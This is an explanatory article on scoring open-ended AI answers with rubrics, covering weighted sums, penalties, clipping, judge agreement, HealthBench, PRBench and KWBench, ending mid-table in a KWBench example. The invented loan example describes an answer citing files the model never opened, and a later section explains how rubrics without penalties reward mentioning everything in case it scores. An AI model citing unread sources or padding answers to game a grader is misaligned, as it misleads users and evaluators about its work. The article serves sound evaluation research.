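# Grading open-ended AI answers by rubric, with critical criteria, penalties and evidence checks

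## How a free-text answer is turned into a score

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring open-ended work, such as an essay, medical advice or a financial report. Developers and testers of large language models (AI systems that write text in reply to a request) use rubrics to score answers that are too long and varied for an answer key. Each criterion is a single statement about the answer, such as "it gives the correct sum due on the loan". A grader, usually another language model called a judge, marks each statement as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks into one number. The simplest formula adds up points. Some benchmark builders also deduct points for known errors, void an answer that fails an essential criterion, or adjust the score according to whether the answer is based on sources the model consulted.

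A program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing each reply with a key, but this rarely works for free text. Two good replies to the question of whether a company can repay a loan may share hardly a sentence, while a bad reply may differ from a good one only by a missing "not". Open-ended evaluations are those with many possible correct responses, typically in fields where objective grading criteria are hard to define, according to *Best Practice* (2026). This guide for outside testers comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Traditional automatic metrics fail on such tasks, according to RAND, an American research institute, and grading by human experts is slow and costly.

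Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, that a single overall mark reduces a judgement of many qualities to a coarse signal. If a judge model reads a whole answer and gives it six out of ten, a developer cannot tell from the mark whether the answer got the facts wrong or was just too long.

### From school essays to AI judges

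School examiners faced the same difficulty long before, because equally knowledgeable readers often gave the same essay very different marks. Examination boards therefore trained readers together on sample papers and combined the marks of two or more of them. In the ASCD article *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), the education researcher James Popham described the two usual ways of scoring. In holistic scoring, the reader considers all the criteria together and gives one overall judgement. In analytic scoring, the reader scores each criterion separately and may then add up the scores.

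Popham thought most rubrics of the time were nearly worthless for teaching. Some had criteria that fitted only one task, such as correctly interpreting a particular picture of a vacuum bottle. Others had criteria too general to explain what made an answer excellent. Many were too long for busy teachers, and users tended to mistake the test for the skill it measured. Task-specific criteria and detailed scoring rules did help different scorers agree more often. But Popham advised rubric writers to give up some agreement when it conflicted with usefulness in the classroom, and recommended three to five criteria.

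AI testers have mostly written long lists of criteria specific to each question instead. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, has 931 criteria, or about 14 per question. Length is less of a problem here because a judge model doesn't tire as a teacher does, but the risk of mistaking the test for the skill is just as great. A high score on the 14 criteria for one question shows how well a model answered that question, and is only indirect evidence of its ability to do research.

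The criteria in these rubrics are also finer than those in a school's analytic rubric, where a reader might give "organization" a mark from one to four. Chen and colleagues call them atomic, meaning that each is a minimal proposition that the grader answers with yes or no. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, puts each criterion to the judge in a separate call. This is meant to prevent what psychologists call the halo effect, in which the judgement of one quality affects the judgement of another. Separate verdicts also let developers see which criteria a model fails and let testers find out which criteria the judges mark unreliably.

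*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example of a judge's prompt, which contains the user's request, the answer and one criterion. The judge must return a 1 if the answer fully meets the criterion and a 0 otherwise, with a brief reason. One of the paper's guidelines is "Do not penalize for weaknesses outside the scope of this criterion." This keeps the verdicts independent, but it also means that a judge checking whether an answer states the sum due must ignore a wrong conclusion. No single verdict covers the whole answer, so the overall score depends on how the formula combines the verdicts.

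### The weighted sum

The usual formula is a weighted sum. Let *w* stand for the weight of a criterion, that is, the points it adds to or takes from the score when it is met, and let *m* be 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

An answer's score is the points it earned divided by the total positive points available. A criterion with a negative weight describes a known error, and an answer that commits the error loses points while the total available stays the same. An answer that meets every positive criterion and commits no listed error therefore scores 1. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, uses this formula. So do Rao and Callison-Burch, who also raise any score below 0 to 0 and lower any score above 1 to 1. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research everyday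 and work questions, uses only positive weights. It takes a plain average of the task scores, so a task with thirty criteria counts no more than a task with five.

People usually choose the weights by judgement. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, gives rubric writers a scale from −3 to +3. A weight of +1 is for a "nice-to-have" detail, and +3 is for something without which the response is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete". These descriptions suggest a difference in kind, but in a weighted sum three nice-to-have details earn as much as one essential item.

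### The loan question

In an invented example, three models are each given a folder of a company's accounts and must say whether the company can repay a loan due in June. The correct conclusion is that it cannot do so without new borrowing. The rubric has four positive criteria and one penalty. One of the positive criteria is critical, meaning that the rubric's author considers any answer that fails it a failure, whatever else it contains.

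| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the company cannot repay without new borrowing (critical) | +5 | met | not met | met |
| States the sum due and the cash held | +3 | met | met | met |
| Names the loan condition that the company would breach | +2 | not met | met | met |
| Names the main uncertainty | +2 | not met | met | met |
| Treats a cancelled credit line as available money (penalty) | −4 | not met | not met | met |
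| **Score on positive points alone** | 12 available | **0.67** | **0.58** | **1.00** |
| Files the answer cites | | opened | opened | never opened |

Answer A is correct but thin. Answer B is otherwise fuller than A, but it misread the due date and so reached the wrong conclusion. Answer C includes everything and would get a perfect score if only positive points counted, but in passing it treats a cancelled credit line as money the company could draw on, and it cites files that the model never opened. None of the five criteria covers whether the model opened the files, and a judge that sees only the text couldn't tell. It would need the tool log, which records what the model searched for, opened and received while it worked.

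The scores of A and B differ by only one point in twelve, and their order depends on the weights. A meets two of the four positive criteria and B meets three, so with equal weights B would win by 0.75 to 0.50 despite its wrong conclusion. Even with the weights in the table, an answer that gave only the correct conclusion would score 5/12, or 0.42, and lose to B.

Giving the conclusion a larger weight can settle the ranking, but a wrong answer can still get a respectable-looking score. The other three positive criteria are worth 7 points together, so a weight of 8 on the conclusion would guarantee that every answer with the right conclusion outranks every answer with the wrong one, penalties aside. B would still score 7/15, or 0.47. In general, an answer that fails one criterion and meets the rest keeps the other criteria's share of the points. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding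 and Enrichment* (2026) defines failure score retention as the largest share an answer can keep after it fails one core criterion.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example in *Not All Criteria Matter*. A wrong reply to a question about the capital of France has a heading and a friendly closing, so it outscores a reply that names Paris when all criteria count equally. To fix this, they have a model compare the criteria two at a time, decide which matters more for the request, and derive the weights from the comparisons. These weights are better than equal ones, but the score is still a sum, so enough minor criteria can outweigh a major one.

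*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls the effect compensation and measures it directly. The experimenters edited a language model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the weighted-sum score changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about one point out of a hundred, which indicates the level of noise. Deleting the critical recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, no more than the noise, so a grader relying on the score could not have told that the recommendation was missing. Adding the name of a relevant item without any analysis of it raised the score by 7.3 points.

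*ExecRubrics* (2026) explicitly states the assumption behind the sum, that each criterion contributes to quality linearly and independently of the others. This is doubtful in the loan case. The breached condition and the main uncertainty are useful to a lender because they support and qualify a conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, the same two details may do harm by making B look careful. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) raises a related objection, that a plain sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory" even when the rubric's author meant some criteria to take priority.

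The sum still has some merit. B got one date wrong, and an analyst who caught the error could reuse nearly everything else. A rule that gave B the same score as a blank page would discard that information and leave a developer with little basis for comparing two weak models. Whether 0.58 is a fair score for B depends on how the score will be used.

### Validity

In measurement, validity is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests in which candidates may use AI, follows the long-standing view in educational testing that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. So the loan rubric is neither valid nor invalid in itself. B's 0.58 supports the conclusion that the answer contains a good part of what an expert would want to see, but not that a lender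 can rely on it. The same is true of C's 1.00, though it is less obvious.

The paper takes two main threats to validity from the psychologist Samuel Messick, and both occur in the examples above. Construct under-representation means the test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. If the loan rubric is meant to measure reliable financial analysis, it leaves out whether the model read the accounts it cites. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores depend on something the test isn't supposed to measure, as when a heading and a friendly closing earn points on a geography question.

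*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the standard procedure for showing that a score is valid for some purpose. The tester states the intended conclusion and the conditions under which the score would support it, gathers evidence on whether those conditions hold, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence to look for, including whether the test covers its whole subject and whether its scores correlate with an outside standard. For the loan rubric, a sensible outside standard would be which answers experienced credit analysts would be willing to act on. Few benchmarks have such evidence. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards institute NIST about its 2026 draft guidance, says that consistent practices to support the validity and reproducibility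 of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### Reproducibility

Reproducibility is how consistently an answer gets the same score when the same judge, a different judge or a human grades it again. It is easier to check than validity because a tester only has to regrade the answers. Scores can differ substantially between judges. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models grade the same three AI research systems on ResearcherBench, OpenAI's system averaged 0.62 with one judge and 0.77 with the other. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, which may be enough for a reader who only wants the ranking. But a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's system covers two thirds of what an expert expects would get a different answer from each judge.

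A reproducible score need not be valid. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on comparisons between pairs of answers. Two of the judges had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, meaning that they gave almost the same verdicts on repeated items, but both had a marked tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the pair. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent without measuring quality at all. Position matters less when a judge checks one criterion on one answer, but consistent scores can still be wrong. If the loan rubric had listed the wrong conclusion as correct, every competent judge would give B the five points.

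The two properties can conflict. *Rubricon* advises leaving out criteria that a simple judge model cannot grade reliably. This helps reproducibility, but in the ResearcherBench test the two judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis and on only 14 to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. A tester who removed the contested criteria would get a more reproducible score, but it would measure a shallower quality. In the loan rubric, the criterion about the main uncertainty would probably be the first removed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of this drift towards whatever a machine can easily score, and recommends that testers check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

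### Raw agreement, kappa and macro-F1

Such a check needs a measure of agreement, and the choice of measure makes a surprising difference. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders coincide. Its weakness is that graders who mark most criteria as met will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader says "met". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

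Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. F1 for "met" is twice the number of criteria that both graders marked as met, divided by the total number of "met" marks from the two graders. F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way.

Suppose a judge model and a human expert both mark the four positive criteria of the loan rubric on 25 answers, which makes 100 verdicts each. In the middle column of the table, most criteria are met. The right-hand column has the same number of disagreements, but "met" and "not met" are equally common.

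| | Mostly met | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 88 | 45 |
| Only the judge says "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the expert says "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "not met" | 2 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 87% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "met" | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

In the mostly-met case, each grader marks "met" 93 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.87, so agreement can exceed chance by at most about 0.13. The judge caught two of the seven failures the expert found. A judge that marked everything as met without reading would have 93% raw agreement, higher than the real judge's, but a kappa of 0 and a macro-F1 of 0.48.

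The same thing happens with real graders. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who judged whether each of 60 dogs was fit for breeding, based on its left eye. They agreed on 53 of the 60, or 88%, yet kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the verdicts were "yes". Agreement was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no". When the researchers kept the same seven disagreements but rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, kappa rose to 0.77.

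Statisticians disagree about how to treat this effect. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it begins to show once one verdict accounts for more than about 60% of cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement and two alternative indices. Kowalska and colleagues would keep kappa and report other figures beside it, which seems better for rubrics. The rare verdict is often the important one, since a failed critical criterion is a "not met" among many "mets", and a low kappa may be the only warning that the judge keeps missing such failures. But kappas from two benchmarks are not comparable if the share of met criteria differs.

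Published agreement figures need the same care. In the ResearcherBench test, the two judges agreed 78.5% of the time with a kappa of 0.53, which implies that they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a well-known set of paired answers, has a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance can't explain all of that gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78 if the three verdicts (first answer better, second better, tie) were equally common. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that human graders called a tie, which probably explains much of the difference.

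## HealthBench and deductions for listed errors

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which an answer can lose points as well as earn them. Later benchmarks in medicine, law and finance have copied its scoring formula. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from a layperson or a health professional. The model under test writes the next answer, and a judge grades it by criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a re-implementation in a UK government collection of AI tests, 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. The benchmark has more than 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points.

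The judge, originally OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, checks one criterion at a time and gives a short explanation with each verdict.

### The formula step by step

In a worked example from Inspect Evals, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. The rubric awards points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin (+5), giving safety instructions (+7), addressing the fear of needles (+6) and telling her to consult her doctor about the dose (+4). It deducts points for inventing clinical information (−8) and for an overly technical explanation (−2).

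The score is the usual weighted sum, divided by the 22 positive points available. That total excludes the penalties because a perfect answer would trigger neither. An answer that meets the four positive criteria and commits neither error scores 22/22, or 1. If the same answer also made up a test result, it would score 14/22, or 0.64. An answer that made both errors and met none of the positive criteria would score −10/22, or −0.45.

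Since only positive points enter the denominator, the effect of an error on the score depends on how many positive points the rubric contains. The invented test result lowers the score by 0.36 here, but the same −8 would lower it by only 0.13 in a rubric with 60 positive points. So a physician who adds more positive criteria also reduces the effect of every error, probably without intending to.

In the loan question, the −4 penalty for counting the cancelled credit line lowers answer C's score from 12/12 (1.00) to 8/12 (0.67). C now ties with answer A, which was correct but thin. B stays at 0.58.

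A and C tie only because the penalty happens to equal the combined value of the two details that A left out, at 2 points each. With a penalty of −3, C would score 0.75 to A's 0.67, and with −5 it would score 0.58. The two answers are hardly equivalent for a lender, who could use A as it stands but would have to find the false statement in C. A developer who only wants to know how far each model is from a complete answer may accept the tie.

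### Clipping each answer or only the average

HealthBench clips negative scores to 0 because they are awkward to publish. The stage at which this happens affects the final score. In the Inspect Evals version, a single answer can have a negative score, and only the average over all conversations is clipped. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench consultations, follows the same rule, as does *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). But the scoring pseudocode in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) clips each answer separately.

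Suppose two models answer the same two questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average, clipped at the end | Average of clipped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uneven model | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The steady model wins if the scorer clips only the average, and the uneven model wins if the scorer clips each answer. Clipping each answer can never lower a model's average, and it most helps models that sometimes give very bad answers. Once an answer has reached zero, further errors don't lower its score, so a blank page, a useless answer and a dangerous one all score the same. For a test that should detect harmful advice, clipping only the average seems clearly better.

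An example from Ravichandran and colleagues shows what is lost when negative scores are clipped to 0. A doctor writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure. The rubric gives +10 for an instruction to call for help in the first sentence or two, −10 for failing to direct the doctor to emergency help, +7 for mentioning fluids and +8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The answer mentioned fluids but met neither of the other positive criteria, and it triggered the penalty. Its score is (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12, which is clipped to 0.

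The difference may also affect a published comparison between GPT-5 and DR. INFO, a medical assistant sold by the company Synduct. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work at Synduct, report that DR. INFO scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and compare this with the 0.46 that OpenAI published for GPT-5. If Synduct's code matches its pseudocode, some of the gap comes from clipping. It is hard to guess how much, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.02 on this subset, and an average that low probably mixes positive scores with many negative ones.

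*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 649 Chinese legal questions with criteria worth −10 to +10, reports average scores without clipping them. One small legal model averaged −0.02% on the hardest consultation questions, slightly below the zero that a blank answer would score if it triggered no penalties.

### When a doubtful claim is worth making

Penalties change what a model should do when it is unsure. Suppose the loan rubric gave +2 for naming the condition the company would breach and −4 for naming a wrong one. A model has a condition in mind but may be mistaken. Let *g* be the points it gains if the claim is right, *d* the points it loses if the claim is wrong, and *p* the probability that it is right. If leaving the claim out earns nothing and costs nothing, making it raises the expected score when

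$$p\,g-(1-p)\,d>0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{d}{g+d}$$

For +2 and −4, the threshold is 4/6, or two thirds. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.4 points on average by naming the condition, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.8. When the gain and loss are equal, the threshold is one half. The main argument for penalties is that without them the threshold is zero, so the best strategy is to mention everything that might be on the list.

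Some real rubrics also penalise omissions, as in the haemophilia case, and this lowers the threshold. If the loan rubric took *m* points off any answer that named no condition, the threshold would fall to (*d* − *m*)/(*g* + *d*). With *m* = 2, it would be one third.

Clipping each answer's score at zero has a similar effect on weak answers. An answer that has earned only *k* points, fewer than *d*, cannot lose more than *k*, so the threshold becomes *k*/(*g* + *k*). If an answer has earned one point, a guess worth +2 if right and −4 if wrong raises the expected score when it has a better than one in three chance of being right. If the answer has earned no points, any guess that might be right raises the expected score, so the penalty discourages guessing least on the questions a model understands least.

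Whether a high threshold is desirable depends on who reads the answer. If a patient asks about the dose of a drug, leaving out the number is better than getting it wrong, because a wrong number may do harm that the patient cannot foresee, while an answer without one sends the patient to a pharmacist. Leaving out a claim is worse than risking an error in an emergency, or when a doctor asks for a list of possible diagnoses and can easily discard the implausible ones. An answer can also make the claim and say that it is uncertain. The formula favours this only if the rubric's author has worded the penalty so that a hedged claim does not trigger it, for instance with "states as fact that" instead of "mentions that".

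The calculation assumes that the model can estimate its own chance of being right and that the rubric lists the error, since the model loses no points for an error that nobody foresaw.

HealthBench's listed penalties are apparently too few or too small to discourage models from saying more. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a medical model, found that the failures of the base model, Kimi K2.6, came mostly from omitting required points and much less from triggering penalties. Longer answers also tend to score higher, so HealthBench Professional, a later version built from real clinicians' chats, adjusts scores for length. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), this adjustment lowers Claude Opus 5's score from 67.9 to 57.8 out of 100.

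### How large a penalty should be

HealthBench's physicians could choose any whole number from −10 to +10 except zero for each criterion, and two physicians may well mean different things by −6. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) tried to make the choice more uniform by having experts first pick one of six severity levels for a criterion, then a number within that level's range. PRBench has 1,100 questions in finance and law from 182 professionals, and each question has 10 to 30 criteria.

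| Level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Without it the answer fails to address the question |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Clearly improves the answer but is not required |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | An optional improvement |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | A minor flaw or irrelevant tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A significant error in an answer that is still generally valid |
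| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | An error that makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

The loan rubric would need changes to fit this scale. Its critical conclusion is worth +5, which PRBench would class as important but not required. An expert who thought every answer needed that conclusion would have to give it at least 8 points.

The levels probably make weights more consistent, but the arithmetic doesn't match the descriptions, as on MoReBench's scale. One PRBench question asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. Its rubric has at least four criteria worth +10 and three worth +7, or 61 positive points. An answer that met all of them but also contained an error of the worst kind (−10) would still score about 0.84, even though it is invalid by the definition in the table.

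A separate count of severe penalties would be more informative here than the average. Hisada and colleagues report one for their Japanese benchmark, where the leading commercial models triggered 34 to 42 penalties of 8 points or more, compared with 74 to 95 for smaller open and Japanese models. A hospital choosing between two models with similar averages would presumably want this figure.

Akyürek and colleagues noticed another difficulty. Under the usual formula, an author who rewords "discusses the wrong tax rule" (−4) as "avoids the wrong tax rule" (+4) changes the scores, although the two criteria cover the same behaviour. Adding more penalties also lowers averages without any change in the models. They therefore propose a second score, which they call min-normalized. If *P* is the total of the positive points and *N* the size of all the penalties together, it is

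$$\frac{\text{points earned}+N}{P+N}$$

For the loan question, *P* is 12 and *N* is 4. A and C both get 12/16, or 0.75, and B gets 11/16, or 0.69. The answers would get the same scores if the author had replaced the penalty with +4 for not counting the cancelled credit line. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no clipping, and the order of the answers to any one question stays the same.

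The drawback is that a blank answer scores 4/16, or 0.25, because it cannot contain the penalized error. Akyürek and colleagues keep the usual formula for their overall scores. They use the alternative to compare models on single categories, such as financial accuracy, because the usual formula would divide by zero if a question had only penalties in that category.

### How far the judge agrees with physicians

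All of this arithmetic depends on correct verdicts. OpenAI had physicians mark HealthBench criteria as met or not met, and compared the judge's verdicts with theirs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where each case is one criterion applied to one answer. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would have a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

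The physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases, so no judge could have agreed with all of them. *MeditronFO* (2026) used the same measure to compare each physician's verdicts with those of the others and got 0.672. A newer judge model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 0.698. A good judge model therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does.

Training the physicians better might not raise this ceiling much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the individual case. Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked information they needed, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

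The physicians' verdicts in this validation cover only 34 criteria, which recur in many conversations. Most of HealthBench's criteria, including penalties for very particular errors, each apply to a single conversation, and the 0.709 is at best indirect evidence for those. PRBench's check used criteria specific to each question, and its judge, o4-mini, agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.59. But the judge's kappa pools penalties with ordinary criteria, so the judge could still be unreliable on penalties.

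### When "met" means that the answer is bad

Penalties can confuse a judge because "met" counts against the answer, whereas on an ordinary criterion it counts for it. A judge that mixes up the two returns the opposite of the right verdict. For example, on the loan criterion "treats a cancelled credit line as available money", if the judge finds no such mistake in answer A but returns "met" to signal approval, A drops from 0.67 to 0.33. If it finds the mistake in C but returns "not met" to signal disapproval, C rises from 0.67 to 1.00.

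OpenAI's prompt for the HealthBench judge is meant to prevent this. As reproduced in *RubricHub* (2026), it instructs the judge to return "whether the criteria is met, and not whether the response is good", and gives two examples. In one, a user asks whether smoking is healthy, the assistant correctly says no, and the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information". The right verdict is "not met", because the information was accurate. In the other, the criterion is "is overly verbose" and the answer is concise, so the verdict is again "not met". The judge also receives the criterion's points, and a minus sign indicates that the criterion describes a fault.

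The LexRubric prompt by Chen and colleagues has similar examples from law, but also adds a section on negative criteria alone and a last line stating whether the criterion at hand is negative. It also addresses a subtler source of error, since a penalty often mentions what a good answer would have done. In one LexRubric question, a man asks about an admirer who sent him money and later sued him to get it back as a loan. An answer loses 8 points if it accepts that the money was a loan without questioning this or offering counterarguments. A judge that looks for counterarguments and finds them may return "met" by mistake. The prompt explains that such features only show where the problem lies, and that the judge should check for the problem itself.

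Rubric authors make the same mistake. Japanese physicians who reviewed HealthBench criteria for Hisada and colleagues found one that deducted 8 points for telling a caller what to do as emergency services arrive, which is good advice. Another gave +10 for "incorrectly" stating that a herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines, although the statement is correct. One rubric on postnatal depression, apparently merged from the work of several physicians, gave +7 for suggesting a split or skipped dose of an antidepressant and −10 for recommending such a change without consulting the psychiatrist. No prompt can fix these errors, because a judge that follows the criterion exactly will produce the wrong score.

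A penalty that is right in one country can also be wrong in another. In an example from Hisada and colleagues, an answer to a question about chest pain sensibly told the user to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number. It scored 0.51 under the rubric that was only translated, because that rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalized the answer for not recommending aspirin. It scored 0.84 under the adapted rubric.

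### An experiment on negated criteria

Han and Kim (*Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, 2026) tested how much the wording of a criterion affects the judge. They took 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, such as whether the helper asks about the client's situation before giving advice. Each criterion had four versions: an affirmative one, a negated one with the same meaning, one with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and one with an equivalent exception ("this does not apply if the client has asked for advice"). Each version was in both Korean and English.

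Six inexpensive models from three companies judged 60 real conversations translated into Korean and 144 short constructed ones. The design doesn't require correct answers from human graders, because if a model gives different verdicts on two versions with the same meaning, at least one must be wrong.

The models changed their verdict between the affirmative and the negated version in 14.1% of cases with Korean criteria and 12.1% with English criteria. On the constructed conversations with Korean criteria, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. Models from different companies also agreed less with each other on the more complicated wordings. The table gives their average kappa on the constructed conversations.

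| Wording of the criterion | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| With a condition | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| With an exception | 0.60 | 0.73 |

In one case, the criterion was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing", and the counsellor had summarized. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned "violated", explaining that the counsellor did summarize. It correctly identified what the counsellor did but applied the criterion backwards. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a similar error, in which a judge correctly identified a failure in its explanation but still returned "met". A tester who spot-checks only the explanations would miss such errors.

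Han and Kim also tried the common remedy of showing the judge one example that satisfies the criterion and one that violates it. On negated criteria, this raised the kappa from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean and from 0.78 to 0.85 in English. The examples in the HealthBench and LexRubric prompts may help to a similar degree, but they are unlikely to remove the problem.

The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, and a Claude model wrote all the materials, which may have favoured the Claude judges. The sharpest drops came from five of the twelve criteria, each tested on only 12 constructed conversations. Stronger models may have much less trouble. Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim ran for reference, changed its verdict between affirmative and negated versions in 3.5% of the constructed cases with Korean criteria and in none with English ones.

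A penalty also differs from a negated criterion, because it can be worded affirmatively. For "Treats a cancelled credit line as available money", the judge only has to decide whether the answer does this. The scorer applies the minus sign later, when adding up the points. The experiment is most relevant to penalties that begin with "fails to", where the judge must handle a negation and a reversed meaning of "met" at the same time.

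Such penalties are often redundant too. In the haemophilia rubric, "fails to direct the user to call emergency" (−10) largely repeats the +10 for telling the user to call for help. An answer that promptly gives the instruction scores 20 points more than one that omits it, in a rubric with only 25 positive points. The Japanese reviewers deleted several mirror-image penalties like this one. PRBench's instructions rule them out by forbidding two criteria for the same mistake. They also tell authors to word every criterion, good or bad, as something present in the answer.

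## KWBench and the rule that one critical failure scores zero

A penalty lowers a score, but an answer can make up the loss elsewhere. In the PRBench example, an answer with the most serious kind of error could still score 0.84. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) prevents this by giving zero to any answer that fails even one critical criterion.

KWBench, which the company Clio AI released in April 2026, has 223 professional tasks from fields such as contract negotiation, fraud analysis and clinical pharmacy. It tests whether a model can work out for itself what kind of problem it faces. In one task, a manager who can pay at most $195,000 wants to hire a candidate who claims to have an offer of $210,000 elsewhere. The prompt doesn't hint that she is bluffing, but the file suggests it, since the figure is above the market range and her interview questions were about work-life balance, not pay. A model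 that simply helps the manager get closer to $210,000 has misread the problem. Every model can run code, so weak arithmetic should not explain a failure.

Most of the tasks (185) come from real incidents, and Maloo adapted the other 38 from existing benchmarks, including HealthBench.

### The formula

Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria in three tiers. Five mandatory criteria, KWBench's name for critical criteria, test whether the answer recognizes the problem. Five "good-to-have" criteria test its depth, and five "ideal" criteria look for what an experienced practitioner would add. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks each criterion separately. If *g* is the share of good-to-have criteria that the answer meets and *i* the share of ideal ones, then

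$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any mandatory criterion fails}\\[2pt] 0.40+0.35\,g+0.25\,i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An answer that meets only the five mandatory criteria scores 0.40. If it also meets four good-to-have and three ideal criteria, it scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.15, or 0.83.

Under this formula, an answer that meets 14 of the 15 criteria scores 0.95 if it misses an ideal one, 0.93 if it misses a good-to-have one, and 0 if it misses a mandatory one. The answer that misses a mandatory criterion ranks below an answer that meets only the five mandatory criteria. A single verdict can change the score by up to 1, compared with 0.07 in a plain average of 15 criteria.

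### A performance plan for a hostile employee

Maloo uses an example task to explain how the mandatory criteria came about. In it, a manager must draft the goals of a performance improvement plan, a formal list of what an employee must achieve to keep the job. The employee is a skilled engineer, but three colleagues have resigned or transferred in the past year because of him. He sued a former employer for wrongful termination and settled out of court. He is also the only person who can maintain three critical systems, which he has barely documented. The file includes his remark, "My last company tried to push me out too."

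In Maloo's reading, this man is preparing another lawsuit, so the plan is a legal document rather than a coaching tool. To write the criteria, Maloo imagined the plan a manager would conventionally draft and asked how each part could go wrong.

| Mandatory criterion | The conventional plan | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal depends on the engineer alone | Asks him to take part in code reviews | He argues that colleagues refused to cooperate |
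| Every goal is objective, either done or not done | Asks him to be more professional | He argues that the standard was vague or biased |
| Documenting the critical systems is a main goal | Treats documentation as an extra | He keeps his hold over the systems |
| The answer acknowledges the risk of a lawsuit and explains that the goals must stand up in court | Treats the earlier lawsuit as background | His lawyer shows that the manager misread the situation |
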